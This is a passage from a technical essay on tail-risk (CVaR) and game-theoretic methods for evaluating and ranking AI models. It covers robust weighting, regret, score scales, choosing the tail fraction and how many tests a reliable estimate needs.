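The same thing happened with AgentBench, which compared 25 language models on eight tasks. GPT-4 had the best score on every task except web shopping. The adversary put 0.865 of the weight on web shopping and 0.135 on household tasks, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo tied for first place. A tie at those weights implies that GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo on household tasks was about 6.4 times its deficit in web shopping, and that the adversary cancelled this lead by giving web shopping most of the weight.

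Their most striking case compares seven prompts for getting a language model to summarise descriptions of invented tourist destinations. Each of five tasks had three texts and nine questions, and a prompt scored well if its summaries were short but still contained the answers. Prompt 6, which told the model to use simple words, was the strong Condorcet winner, meaning it beat each other prompt on more tasks than it lost. Nash averaging used only two of the five tasks (with weights of 0.56 and 0.44) and put prompt 6 last, though the printed ranking leaves out one of the seven prompts. The prompts' scores were close together, so the ranking would not have been very stable anyway, but discarding three of the five tasks makes it less stable.

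### What a cap would repair

A cap on each task's weight would stop the adversary from concentrating on so few tasks. If n tasks start with equal weight, the adversary would have to put weight on at least αn of them, which at α = 0.2 means at least 11 of the 54 Atari games. On AgentBench at α = 0.5, web shopping could get at most a quarter of the weight, and the rest would go to tasks where GPT-4 came first.

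A cap would not guarantee that the Condorcet winner comes first. In the ten-scenario example from the beginning, system A beats system B in eight scenarios, so A is the Condorcet winner, but B has a much higher CVaR at α = 0.2. Counting wins ignores how badly A fails in the other two scenarios. Lanctot and colleagues prefer to treat each task as a voter that ranks the agents, which avoids rescaling scores but discards the size of every win and loss. That works well when scores on different tasks aren't comparable, but the size of the losses is what matters most to an evaluator who worries about severe failures.

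A cap wouldn't solve the problem of scale either. On raw Atari scores, Skiing would get the full weight allowed no matter which agents took part. The equilibrium weights would still depend on which agents the evaluator included. A system's own CVaR doesn't depend on the other systems unless the evaluator rescales its scores against theirs.

A cap would also bring back the sensitivity to copied tasks that Nash averaging removes, because two copies can together hold twice the weight of one task. At α = 2/3, adding the variant of task 3 to the earlier example lowers A's CVaR from 82.5 to 79.6 and raises C's from 76.5 to 81.9, so C overtakes A. An evaluator who identifies the copies can prevent this by dividing one task's base weight among them.

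Lanctot and colleagues disagree that a rating should ignore copies of tasks, because the user then can't make one task count more than another. In one of their examples, which compares language models on broad criteria such as accuracy and bias, a cautious user counts toxicity five times and bias and fairness three times each. YaLM then ranks first under most voting rules, although it was not the overall winner when every criterion counted once. Capped weights offer a compromise. The evaluator can give more important tasks larger base weights, and the adversary can multiply each weight by at most 1/α.

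### Rewarding tasks that separate the models

Another way to restrain the adversary is to change its payoff. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-player game in which two players each pick a model and the third picks a task. Each model player receives its own model's score minus the rival's. The task player receives the size of that difference, so it gains nothing by picking a task that every model fails.

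Games with three players can have many Nash equilibria with different payoffs, and finding one can be intractable. Marris and colleagues use coarse correlated equilibria instead. Such an equilibrium is a joint distribution over the players' moves under which no player would gain on average by committing to a fixed move. A model's deviation rating is the average gain from committing to that model, which is zero at best and negative for weaker models.

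To compute deviation ratings, a linear programme first finds the joint distribution that minimises the largest gain. The algorithm fixes the ratings of the moves that reach this gain, then repeats the procedure for the remaining moves until all are rated. Copying a model or task only adds a constraint identical to an existing one, so the ratings stay the same. In two-player zero-sum games, deviation ratings differ from Nash averages only by a constant.

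Marris and colleagues rated language models on LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks, using data from August 2024. Four models tied for first place: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Each had a speciality, such as generating code for Claude and summarising for Gemini. Game-theoretic ratings typically produce such ties, which are informative if the user can deploy several models but don't help someone who has to choose one.

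It's hard to test whether one rating method is better than another. Marris and colleagues say that no general quantitative measure exists, and rely mainly on proofs of properties such as indifference to copies. They also simulated model development, starting with eight random strategies per player. In each round they rated the strategies and replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. They then measured how far the population was from an equilibrium of the full game. In a zero-sum game, selecting by either deviation rating or plain average brought the population closer to equilibrium. Only deviation ratings did so in a game where the players' interests were not strictly opposed.

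### Mixing models for different groups of users

Khalaf, Calmon and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, limit the adversary as CVaR does, but apply the limit to groups of users. Their data are votes in which a person compares two models' answers. They start from the maximal lottery, which Lanctot and colleagues recommend as a voting rule. This lottery is a mixture of models that wins at least half the time, on average, against any model or mixture.

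The maximal lottery treats the mix of voters as fixed. On votes from LMArena, a public site for comparing language models, it put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro, although people who wrote prompts in different languages often had different preferences. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, when two voters came from different language groups, their groups preferred opposite models 42% to 47% of the time.

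A robust lottery is the mixture with the best guarantee when the adversary can change the group weights as well as the opponent. The adversary can move at most a fraction ρ of the total weight between groups. At ρ = 0 this is the ordinary maximal lottery, and at ρ = 1 the adversary can put all the weight on one group. A linear programme finds the mixture and can include extra conditions, such as a limit on average cost.

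With ρ = 1, the robust lottery on the LMArena votes gave 36% of the weight to Gemini 2.5 Pro, 30% to DeepSeek R1, 27% to an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and 7% to Claude Opus 4. Khalaf and colleagues then tested lotteries on the fifth of the votes they had held back. As ρ increased, win rates rose in the groups where they had been lowest and fell modestly where they had been highest. They found the same pattern in HUMAINE, a dataset of comparisons in which they grouped people by ethnicity. On LMArena, the gap between win rates on the fitted votes and on the held-back votes shrank from about 6% to about 2%, so the robust lottery also overfit less.

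No lottery can guarantee a win rate above 50%, because the opponent can always play the same lottery. When groups disagree, the guaranteed win rate can be lower. The held-out win rates were below 50% in every group shown.

Khalaf and colleagues also suggest a way to choose ρ when the only uncertainty comes from estimating the group shares from a sample. With K groups and n votes, they set

ρ = √(K/n) + √((2/n) ln(2/δ)),

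where δ is the accepted chance of error, and use 1 if the formula gives more than that. For four groups, 10,000 votes and δ = 0.05, ρ is about 0.05. This covers sampling error alone. If the people who will use the model differ from the people who voted, the evaluator needs a larger ρ, and the formula can't say how much larger.

Developers often release several versions of one model. Adding versions that are no better than the original against any opponent doesn't change the weight a robust lottery places on other developers' models.

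### Other limits on the weights

Robust lotteries limit the adversary by total variation distance, which is the total amount of weight moved. This limit can let the adversary raise a rare group's weight much further than CVaR's cap does. Suppose a group makes up 2% of the base weight. The adversary can raise it to 8% under CVaR's cap at α = 0.25, but to 27% under a total variation limit of ρ = 0.25.

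Researchers in distributionally robust optimisation look for the option with the best worst-case result across a stated set of distributions. They use several other limits on the adversary's weights. Here, pᵢ is scenario i's base weight and wᵢ is the weight the adversary gives it.

- CVaR limits the largest ratio wᵢ/pᵢ.
- Total variation limits half the sum of the absolute changes |wᵢ − pᵢ|.
- A chi-squared limit applies to Σ (wᵢ − pᵢ)²/pᵢ, so one large change uses up more of the budget than several small ones. The worst weights fall in a straight line as the score rises, until they reach zero.
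- A Kullback–Leibler (KL) limit applies to Σ wᵢ ln(wᵢ/pᵢ). The worst weights fall exponentially as the score rises, and while the limit is tight enough to matter they usually never reach zero.
- Group weights let the adversary reweight whole groups but not the scenarios within a group, so it can't single out one bad test.

System X, with scores of 1, 0.2 and 0.6, shows how much the choice matters. CVaR's worst weights for X are 0, 1/2 and 1/2. In the table, each of the other adversaries has just enough freedom to choose these weights, but chooses the worst ones available to it.

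| Limit on the adversary | Worst weights | X's score |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 1/2 (CVaR) | 0, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Chi-squared, 0.5 | 0.04, 0.62, 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Total variation, 1/3 | 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.33 |
| KL, 0.405 | 0.05, 0.75, 0.20 | 0.32 |

The other three adversaries all put more than half of the weight on scenario 2, which the cap forbids. The cap is also easier to interpret than a KL limit of 0.405, which means little to most readers of an evaluation. It limits how many times more common a scenario may become, and people can understand that without knowing any of these formulas.

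### Learning the model and the weights together

So far the evaluator has chosen among finished systems. A developer can play the same game while training a model, choosing the model's parameters instead of a system while the adversary weights training examples instead of scenarios. Training uses losses, so the developer tries to lower the weighted average and the adversary tries to raise it.

The obvious method is to sort all the training examples by loss, put the weight on the worst ones and update the model. This requires running the model on the whole dataset before each update, because every update changes the losses. Modern training avoids this by using a small random batch for each update.

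Truncation applies the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula to such batches. It keeps a threshold, ignores every example whose loss is below it, and divides the gradients of the rest by α. This works poorly because, as Curi and colleagues explain, only about a fraction α of each batch provides information, and dividing by α makes the remaining gradients very large. With α = 0.01 and a batch size of 100, a batch contains one useful example on average, and its gradient is multiplied by 100. About 37% of batches contain no useful examples.

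Keeping the worst few examples of each batch, whatever their losses, avoids empty batches but tends to underestimate the average loss on the worst part of the whole dataset. If losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the worst tenth of the dataset averages 0.95, but the worst example in a random batch of ten averages only 0.91 because some batches contain no very bad examples.

Curi and colleagues' algorithm, AdaCVaR, learns which examples are difficult and draws them more often. It keeps a positive number vᵢ, initially 1, for each of the N training examples. Each round has four steps, where k is αN rounded down.

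1. The sampler turns the numbers into probabilities qᵢ, none of them above the cap of 1/k, and draws one example.
2. The learner updates the model by one ordinary gradient step on that example. It makes no correction for the uneven sampling, because the uneven sampling is what puts more weight on difficult examples.
3. The sampler records the example's loss divided by its probability qᵢ, and zero for every other example. Over many draws these estimates average out to the true losses.
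4. The sampler multiplies the drawn example's vᵢ by the exponential of a small constant times the recorded value. The higher the loss, the more likely the example is to come up again.

The sampler's problem is a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". The sampler receives only the loss of the example it drew, just as a gambler learns only the payout of the machine they played.

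The first step has to respect the cap of 1/k on each example's weight. The most extreme weights allowed put 1/k on each of k examples, so the adversary is in effect looking for the worst set of k examples. A standard bandit algorithm would keep a separate number for every possible set, and with 1,000 examples and k = 10 there are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets. AdaCVaR instead gives each set a probability proportional to the product of its members' vᵢ, a simple case of a determinantal point process. The probability qᵢ is the chance that a set drawn this way includes example i, divided by k. That chance can't exceed 1, so qᵢ can't exceed 1/k.

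With three examples and k = 2, the cap is 1/2, and each example starts with a probability of 1/3. If the second example's number rises to 4, the two pairs that include it each have a product of 4, and the remaining pair has a product of 1. The second example is then in the set 8/9 of the time, so its probability is half that, 4/9, and the other two have 5/18 each. As its number grows further, its probability approaches 1/2 but never reaches it.

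Curi and colleagues analyse each player by its regret, which is how much worse it does over all T rounds than the best single choice in hindsight. They prove that the sampler's regret is at most of the order of √(TN ln N), so the bound on its average regret per round shrinks towards zero, but slowly. Ignoring the constant in the bound, guaranteeing an average regret of 0.1 takes 100 × N ln N rounds. For 50,000 examples, that is over a thousand times the size of the dataset, far more than most developers would train for. The bound covers the worst possible sequence of losses, so the sampler may do much better in practice.

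The learner's regret depends on the type of model. If the loss is convex in the parameters, so that any local minimum is a global one, ordinary gradient steps give a regret of order √T. For neural networks, Curi and colleagues have to assume a procedure that finds nearly the best parameters for any given weights. Finding such parameters is NP-hard in general, although gradient descent often does well in practice.

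Let R be the sum of the sampler's and the learner's regrets over T rounds. For any fixed weights within the cap, the average weighted loss of the T successive models exceeds their average loss under the sampler's weights by at most the sampler's regret divided by T. The average under the sampler's weights exceeds any fixed model's average loss under the same weights by at most the learner's regret divided by T. Because the sampler's weights stay within the cap, a fixed model's average loss under them is no higher than its CVaR. So the T models, used as a mixture, have a CVaR at most R/T above the lowest that any single model can reach.

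This guarantee applies to a mixture like the one of X and Y, which sends each request to one of the T models at random. If the losses are convex, the developer can average the models' parameters to get a single model that is at least as good. There is no such guarantee for neural networks, whether the developer averages the parameters or keeps only the last model, as most would.

Curi and colleagues report that AdaCVaR was effective in tests on large convex problems and on deep neural networks. They found that truncation can work in principle for convex problems but tends to fail when training on random batches, especially with neural networks.

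## What the worst fraction is taken over

Every calculation so far started from a list of scores and their base weights. An evaluator produces that list by deciding what counts as one result, which scenarios to include and what scale to score them on, and then decides how much of the list to average. Any of these decisions can reverse a ranking even if the systems' behavior doesn't change.

### Single runs, scenarios and groups

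The two systems from the earlier example each fail 10% of their runs over ten scenarios, here with ten runs per scenario. System P fails one run in each scenario, while system Q fails all ten runs in a single scenario.

| Summary | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| CVaR over scenario averages, α = 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| CVaR over single runs, α = 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of each scenario's worst run | 0 | 0.9 |

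CVaR over scenario averages is low when failures are concentrated in a few scenarios. If each scenario stands for a type of user, Q fails one type every time, while P occasionally fails users of every type. CVaR over single runs is the same for P and Q, but it makes more sense when one bad run does lasting damage in any scenario, such as when an agent deletes a company's database.

At the same α, CVaR over runs is never higher than CVaR over scenario averages. An adversary who reweights runs can match any reweighting of scenarios by scaling all of a scenario's runs by the same factor, and can also put more weight on the unlucky runs within a scenario.

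Some published evaluations take CVaR over runs and others over tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) takes it over single runs of an agent, each with its own difficulty level and random seed, and uses α = 0.2 by default. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) takes it over tasks, with the hardest 10% as the tail. Abhishek and colleagues sampled one answer per prompt, so their data can't separate prompts a model always handles badly from prompts where it was unlucky once. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes scenarios, task instances and repeated samples. It also warns that succeeding on a single attempt, on at least one of several attempts, and on every attempt are different abilities, and that no one of these measures can replace the others.

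### Taking the minimum within each scenario

P and Q swap places if the evaluator takes the worst run of each scenario and averages the results. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, use this rule for a public dashboard based on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 safety benchmarks. Each item appears in four variants, which change its wording, register or framing, or ask the model to reconsider its answer. It also appears in a simulated deployment with a system prompt and supporting documents. The worst-case score is the average of each item's lowest result.

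Worst-case scores under this rule were 14.8 to 36.6 points lower than the ordinary averages. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.7 Flash all had averages between 72.3 and 72.5, but their worst-case scores were 35.8, 50.3 and 49.3. Llama therefore had many more items on which at least one version of the request produced a bad answer.

This rule assumes an adversary who can choose the version of each request but can't make some requests more common than others. That describes a malicious user who rewords a request until the model complies. CVaR over scenario averages instead assumes that the mix of requests can change but nobody chooses the wording to cause a failure.

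The item minimum also depends on how many versions the evaluator tries. If a model failed each of five versions independently 10% of the time, it would pass all five on 59% of items. Adding a version can lower an item's score but never raise it, so two dashboards are comparable only if they use the same number of versions. *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark for data-science agents, makes this number explicit. It reports the share of tasks that an agent passes in all three runs. For tasks scored by loss, it takes the worst loss in each possible set of k attempts and averages these over all the sets.

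Mistakes in the tests also push the item minimum down. A human rater judged that 83% of a sample of Emmerson and colleagues' rewritten items still tested the original harm, but only 67% of the sampled items on harmful manipulation did. If a faulty rewrite lowers a score, that score can become the item's minimum, whereas a rewrite that raises a score usually doesn't change the minimum.

### Units larger than a scenario

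Sometimes a single scenario is too small a unit. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to train a language model to work well on any mixture of the topics in its training text. CVaR over sentences was too conservative, because the hardest sentences include ungrammatical ones that no model should learn to predict. The method instead groups sentences into topics with a clustering algorithm and takes CVaR over topics, so the adversary can make restaurant reviews more common but can't pick out the garbled sentences. When the training text was 10% reviews and 90% news, this method and an adjustment for topic difficulty (described below) lowered perplexity on reviews, a measure of how badly the model predicts them, by 5.5 points from about 43 with standard training.

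Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, let the evaluator choose the attributes, such as age, race or prompt length, that define a group. They take CVaR over the average loss of cases with the same attributes. Few cases share any one combination of attributes, so they estimate this average with a second model, trained on part of the data to predict the loss from the attributes. They then compute the CVaR of its predictions on the rest of the data, with a correction for prediction errors.

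Adding attributes lets the adversary choose from smaller groups, so the true worst-case loss can only rise or stay the same. In a test with satellite images, the worst-case loss rose considerably when Li and colleagues added the correct label to the attributes. An evaluator should therefore include an attribute only if the mix of its values could plausibly change between testing and use.

### Adding easy scenarios and copying hard ones

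At α = 0.2, system A from the original ten-scenario example has a CVaR of 0.15. Suppose its developer adds ten easy scenarios on which it scores 0.95. The worst fifth now contains four scenarios instead of two, with scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.85 and 0.90, and A's CVaR rises to 0.5125 even though the system has not improved.

As long as the new scenarios fall outside the tail, adding them has the same effect as increasing α. Doubling the suite from ten to twenty scenarios at α = 0.2 is the same as averaging the worst 40% of the original ten. If B also scores 0.95 on the easy scenarios, its CVaR rises only from 0.575 to 0.625. B stays ahead until there are 22 easy scenarios, when A overtakes it, 0.658 to 0.656.

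Copies of hard scenarios have the opposite effect. If the suite contains scenario 10 twice, A's CVaR falls from 0.15 to 0.109. Exact copies don't affect Nash averaging, but each one counts towards CVaR unless the evaluator splits one base weight among them. Emmerson and colleagues reduced duplication by measuring the Jaccard similarity between items, the share of their combined content that they have in common. This method is good at catching near-identical prompts but can miss prompts that make the same request in different words.

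The most natural base weight for a scenario is its frequency in use. The tail is then a share of actual use, and easy scenarios dilute it only in proportion to how often they occur. But with these weights, a rare disaster can have almost no effect on CVaR. If a dangerous request makes up one in 10,000 uses, its weight at α = 0.05 is at most 0.002, so a complete failure on it lowers CVaR by no more than 0.002. An evaluator who cares about that failure should report it separately or give the request a base weight that reflects the consequences of failure.

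Evaluators often don't know these frequencies, so they have to choose the base weights by judgement. Emmerson and colleagues give the simulated deployment as much weight in their ordinary average as the four variants together. Weighting all five versions equally would raise DeepSeek V4 Pro's average from 60 to about 65.

A developer who writes the tests, runs them and publishes the CVaR has an incentive to add easy scenarios. Fixing the suite and its base weights before testing removes most of the opportunity to do so. Abhishek and colleagues, for example, fixed their prompts and categories in advance. Giving each category a fixed total weight also helps, because extra easy prompts then dilute only their own category. The best protection is to publish the score for every scenario, so that anyone can recalculate CVaR with other weights.

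### Impossible scenarios

A scenario that no system can pass is a problem for any worst-case measure. Adding two such scenarios, on which every system scores zero, to the original ten lowers A's CVaR at α = 0.2 to 0.017 and B's to 0.092. Adding three lowers both to zero. Every system's CVaR is zero once these scenarios hold at least α of the base weight.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested agents that navigate mazes in *No Regrets*. A random maze generator sometimes walls off the goal, so they sampled 10,000 levels that had a route to it. They ran each agent ten times on every level, found the worst α% of levels, and ran the agent on those levels again. The reported CVaR comes from the second set of runs, because some levels were in the worst group only through bad luck in the first set. In a version with four robots, they checked that each robot had a route, which doesn't rule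 out levels where the robots block one another.

It is hard to check whether a language model test is possible to pass. A coding task may depend on a missing file, or the answer key for a maths question may be wrong. If every model fails a test, an evaluator should inspect it by hand rather than delete it automatically, since it may be hard but possible.

### When to use regret

Some scenarios are impossible, and others limit how well any system can do. Regret handles both cases. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) defines it as the expected return of the best policy for a level minus the expected return of the agent. On an impossible level the best policy does no better than the agent, so regret is zero and the level falls outside the worst fraction.

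The change can reverse a ranking. Suppose the best achievable scores in three scenarios are 0.3, 1 and 1, and α = 1/3, so CVaR depends only on the worst scenario.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | | |
| System R | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| System S | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

R has the better lowest score, but S comes closer to the best possible score in its worst scenario. A developer deciding what to improve should look at regret, since R can't improve in scenario 1. An operator deciding whether to deploy a system at all should look at the raw score, because a patient who receives a dangerous answer is no better off if every other model would have given the same one.

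For pass/fail tests that the best policy always passes, regret is 1 minus the pass rate, so the tests with the lowest pass rates also have the highest regret. Rutherford and colleagues' filter therefore produces the regret ranking without calculating regret.

To calculate regret, the evaluator needs the best achievable score, which is usually unknown and has to be estimated. Rutherford and colleagues tested two common estimates of regret on 2,500 navigation levels. One was slightly higher on levels that the agent solved more often, where regret should be lower. Evaluators could instead use the highest score of any system they tested, but each system's regret would then depend on which other systems were tested.

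Regret can also be unavoidable. In an example from Beukman and colleagues, two T-shaped mazes look identical to the agent but have their goals at opposite ends. The agent gets 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for failing. It can do no better than guess, which scores 0 on average, while a policy designed for either maze would get 1. Its regret is therefore 1 in both mazes, above the maximum of 0.9 in the ordinary mazes. They worry that an agent trained on high-regret levels would keep seeing the T-mazes and stop learning. In an evaluation, the T-mazes would fill the tail for every agent. An evaluator can avoid this by comparing the agent with the best policy that has the same information.

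Oren and colleagues used a similar correction for topics. Without it, CVaR training focused almost entirely on difficult topics such as long news stories, even where the model had no room to improve. They estimated each topic's difficulty with a simple model that predicts a word from the one before it, and subtracted the estimate from the loss. The simple model estimates the best achievable loss poorly, but if its estimates are too high by the same amount for every topic, the error doesn't affect which topics are in the tail or which model is best.

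### The scale of the scores

CVaR averages the results in the tail, so the distances between scores matter as well as their order. Suppose the tail contains two results, and one system has losses of 0.9 and 0.1 while another has 0.55 twice. The first system's CVaR is 0.5 and the second's is 0.55.

| Losses in the tail | Average loss | Average of −ln(1 − loss) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.20 |
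| 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

The logarithm reverses the ranking by CVaR because it stretches the top of the scale, turning a loss of 0.9 into 2.30 and a loss of 0.99 into 4.61. No increasing transformation can reverse a ranking by quantile, as long as the software picks one of the results instead of interpolating between two, because a quantile then depends only on the order of the results, which the transformation preserves. Multiplying all the losses by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change the ranking by CVaR either.

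Abhishek and colleagues applied this transformation to their harm scores, adding a tiny constant to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. They transformed the scores because most models' tail averages were above 0.96 on the original 0-to-1 scale, which made them hard to tell apart. But they describe both versions as only "ordinally meaningful", which means that the order of two scores is informative but the distance between them may not be, and an average depends on those distances.

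Changing the scale reversed the order of one pair of models. Over the worst 5% of prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher average harm than Qwen3 235B on the original scale (0.971 against 0.967), but a lower one on the logarithmic scale (3.868 against 3.895). The reversal matters little, because the difference on the logarithmic scale was too small to separate the two models statistically. The sizes of the differences between models depend more on the scale than their order does. Abhishek and colleagues emphasise that Llama 3.1 405B's tail risk was more than four times that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but on the original scale it was only 1.3 times as high.

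The tiny constant in the loss transformation also affects CVaR. It was set to one millionth, which gives a prompt with the maximum harm score of 1 a transformed loss of 13.8. One such prompt among the 45 in the tail adds 0.31 to CVaR, over ten times the gap between Gemini and Qwen. With a constant of one billionth, it would add 0.46.

An evaluator can check whether the scale could affect a comparison by sorting each system's tail scores and comparing them rank by rank. If one system is at least as good at every rank, no increasing transformation can put it behind. At α = 0.2, B's two lowest scores are 0.55 and 0.60 and A's are 0.10 and 0.20, so B stays ahead under any such transformation. If neither system is at least as good at every rank, the evaluator needs a scale whose distances are meaningful, such as money lost or hours of repair work. Without such a scale, it is safer to report the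 share of runs that reach a threshold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports this share alongside CVaR, with a default threshold of 0.9.

### Choosing the tail fraction

The choice of α decides between A and B:

| α | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.513 | 0.642 | 0.713 | 0.76 |
| System B | 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.650 | 0.675 | 0.70 |

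A and B tie at α ≈ 0.63, where both have a CVaR of 0.655. B's developer would prefer to report CVaR at any smaller α, and A's developer at any larger one, so an evaluator needs a reason for choosing α that doesn't depend on the results.

The choice of α depends partly on the share of failures that the operator tolerates. An operator who accepts failures in 2% of runs needs α above 0.02, because otherwise a system that meets the standard could score zero. But Bourigault and colleagues point out that if α is larger than the share of imperfect runs, the tail contains all of them, and for a given α, CVaR depends only on the mean. For scores with a maximum of 1, it equals 1 − (1 − mean)/α. In their example above, where 12% of runs were imperfect and the mean was 0.92, CVaR at α = 0.2 is 0.6. To learn how severe the worst failures are, the evaluator needs α below 0.12.

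The choice of α can also depend on how much usage might change. If a type of request could plausibly triple its share, α should be at most 1/3, so that the cap on its weight allows for the increase. Operators can check how much these shares have varied between months or countries, though past variation may be a poor guide when a product reaches a new kind of user.

Li and colleagues suggest choosing α based on the size of the smallest group the evaluator wants to protect. They studied models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. To cover patients of every race aged 50 or older, they set α to the share of the smallest such group, 5%. At that level, the models' worst-case losses were up to six times their average losses. The guarantee covers every group of at least that size, including groups nobody thought to define, as long as the chosen attributes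 can describe them.

The number of tests also limits how small α can be. With 901 prompts, the worst 5% is about 45 prompts and the worst 1% is only nine. If the tolerated failure share or the likely shift in usage requires a smaller α than the data can support, the solution is to run more tests, because a larger α would measure a different quantity.

An evaluator who can't settle on α can instead choose the lowest acceptable average and find the smallest α at which the system meets it. Li and colleagues call this α a certificate of robustness. For an average of 0.6, the certificate is 0.30 for B and 0.52 for A. So B averages at least 0.6 under any reweighting that makes no scenario more than 3.3 times as common, while the limit for A is 1.9 times.

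Singh and colleagues want operators to choose the level themselves, so they trained a model that takes the level as an input. They tested it on bike-rental data divided by season and year, and measured the gap between each model's CVaR and the best achievable CVaR at the level where the model did worst. The gap was 0.42 for their model, 0.66 for a model trained for the worst case and 4.81 for one trained for the average.

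An evaluator can offer the same choice without training anything or running extra tests, by publishing a curve of CVaR for every α. With equal base weights, readers can recover every score from the curve, though not which scenario it came from, because multiplying CVaR by αn gives the running total of the sorted scores. If one system's curve is higher everywhere, operators who use CVaR should choose that system whatever their α. If the curves cross, as A's and B's do, operators whose α values fall on opposite sides of the crossing point should choose different systems.

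Checking a few values of α is less informative. Abhishek and colleagues compared tail fractions of 2.5%, 5% and 10%, and found that the rankings were highly stable. Their rank correlations imply that changing the fraction from 5% to either of the other values swapped exactly one pair of neighbouring models. But all three values are small, and a similar check on A and B would have found no change. Rutherford and colleagues plotted their navigation results over a much wider range of α, and found that training methods with similar averages over all levels performed differently in the tail.

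## How many tests a tail score needs

A CVaR calculated from a test suite is an estimate. If an evaluator drew another 901 prompts from the same source, different prompts would make up the worst 5% and the score would change. How much it changes depends mainly on the number of results in the tail, αn, which is only about 45 at α = 0.05.

Mansouri calls αn the effective tail sample size. He shows that for bounded losses the error shrinks as 1/√(αn), and that no estimation method can beat this rate for every distribution. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many tests, and moving from the worst 5% to the worst 1% without losing precision takes five times as many. Because n counts independent scenarios, near-copies of a prompt and repeated runs of it add less information than new prompts.

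A rough standard error comes from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. The formula is nearly flat around the best threshold, so a small error in the threshold hardly matters, and CVaR behaves like an ordinary average of n numbers. Its standard error is approximately

√( [s² + (1 − α)d²] / (αn) ),

where s is the standard deviation of the results in the tail and d is the distance between CVaR and the quantile where the tail begins. The s² term reflects the spread of results within the tail. The d² term is there because the number of results from the true worst 5% varies between samples. Among 901 prompts it would usually fall between 32 and 58.

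Suppose the worst 5% of losses begin at 0.1 and average 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 901 prompts, the standard error of that average is 0.042, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.22 to 0.38. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take about 195 results in the tail, or 3,900 prompts. For a tail of the same shape at α = 0.01, the same precision would take about 19,500 prompts.

Pass/fail results are a special case. If a system fails 2% of 901 tests, the standard error is 0.0047 for its pass rate and 0.093 for its CVaR at α = 0.05, which is 20 times as large. But the gap between two systems that both fail less than 5% of the time is also 20 times as large, so CVaR makes them neither easier nor harder to tell apart.

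### A guarantee for bounded losses

The standard error is an approximation that can fail when the tail contains few results. Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson (2020), in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, prove a bound that holds for any sample size and any distribution of losses between 0 and 1. If C is the true CVaR and Ĉ is the CVaR of n independent results, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

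C − Ĉ ≤ max{ √(12C ln(1/δ) / (5αn)), 3 ln(1/δ) / (αn) } + C [ √(ln(1/δ) / (2αn)) + ln(1/δ) / (3αn) ].

The left side is how much the test understates the true tail loss, which is the error a safety evaluator worries about most. Every term on the right has αn in its denominator. The maximum accounts for the error from averaging a limited number of tail results. Its square root contains C, so the bound is tighter for systems with smaller tail losses, until the other expression in the maximum becomes larger. Earlier bounds used the full range of the losses in place of C. The terms in square brackets allow for the sample containing too many or too few results from the true tail.

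For a 95% guarantee, δ is 0.025 and ln(1/δ) is 3.69. C appears on both sides of the inequality, so the evaluator has to solve for it. The table does this for a measured tail loss of 0.3 at α = 0.05. The last column is needed because the proof uses Bennett's inequality, a standard result about averages, with a square-root term half its usual size. Restoring the usual constant doubles the square root in the square brackets.

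| Tests | Results in the tail | Approximate 95% interval | Guaranteed upper limit | Limit with the usual constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 901 | 45 | 0.22 to 0.38 | 0.95 | above 1 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.28 to 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 0.29 to 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

With 901 prompts, the guarantee adds almost nothing to the fact that no loss can exceed 1. It is this loose because it has to hold for the worst possible distribution, and most real distributions would produce smaller errors. An evaluator with a few hundred tests therefore has to rely on approximate intervals, and should say that they are approximate.

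The uncertainty matters most when a score decides whether a model is acceptable. Abhishek and colleagues propose excluding every model whose tail loss exceeds a chosen tolerance. A model whose true tail loss is just above the tolerance would pass this filter almost half the time. Comparing the upper end of the interval with the tolerance would let such models through much less often, but would also reject some acceptable models.

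### Losses without a maximum

Scores between 0 and 1 limit how much one result can change the estimate, but money lost by an agent has no such limit. Suppose one task in 10,000 costs a company $1 million, which adds $2,000 to the true CVaR at α = 0.05. An evaluator who runs 901 tasks has a 91% chance of never seeing such a loss, and would underestimate CVaR by about $2,000. If the loss turns up once, it adds about $22,000 to the estimate.

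*Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues, 2018) gives bounds for VaR that hold however heavy the tail is, because a quantile doesn't depend on the size of the losses beyond it. But its bounds for CVaR require large losses to become rare at least exponentially fast.

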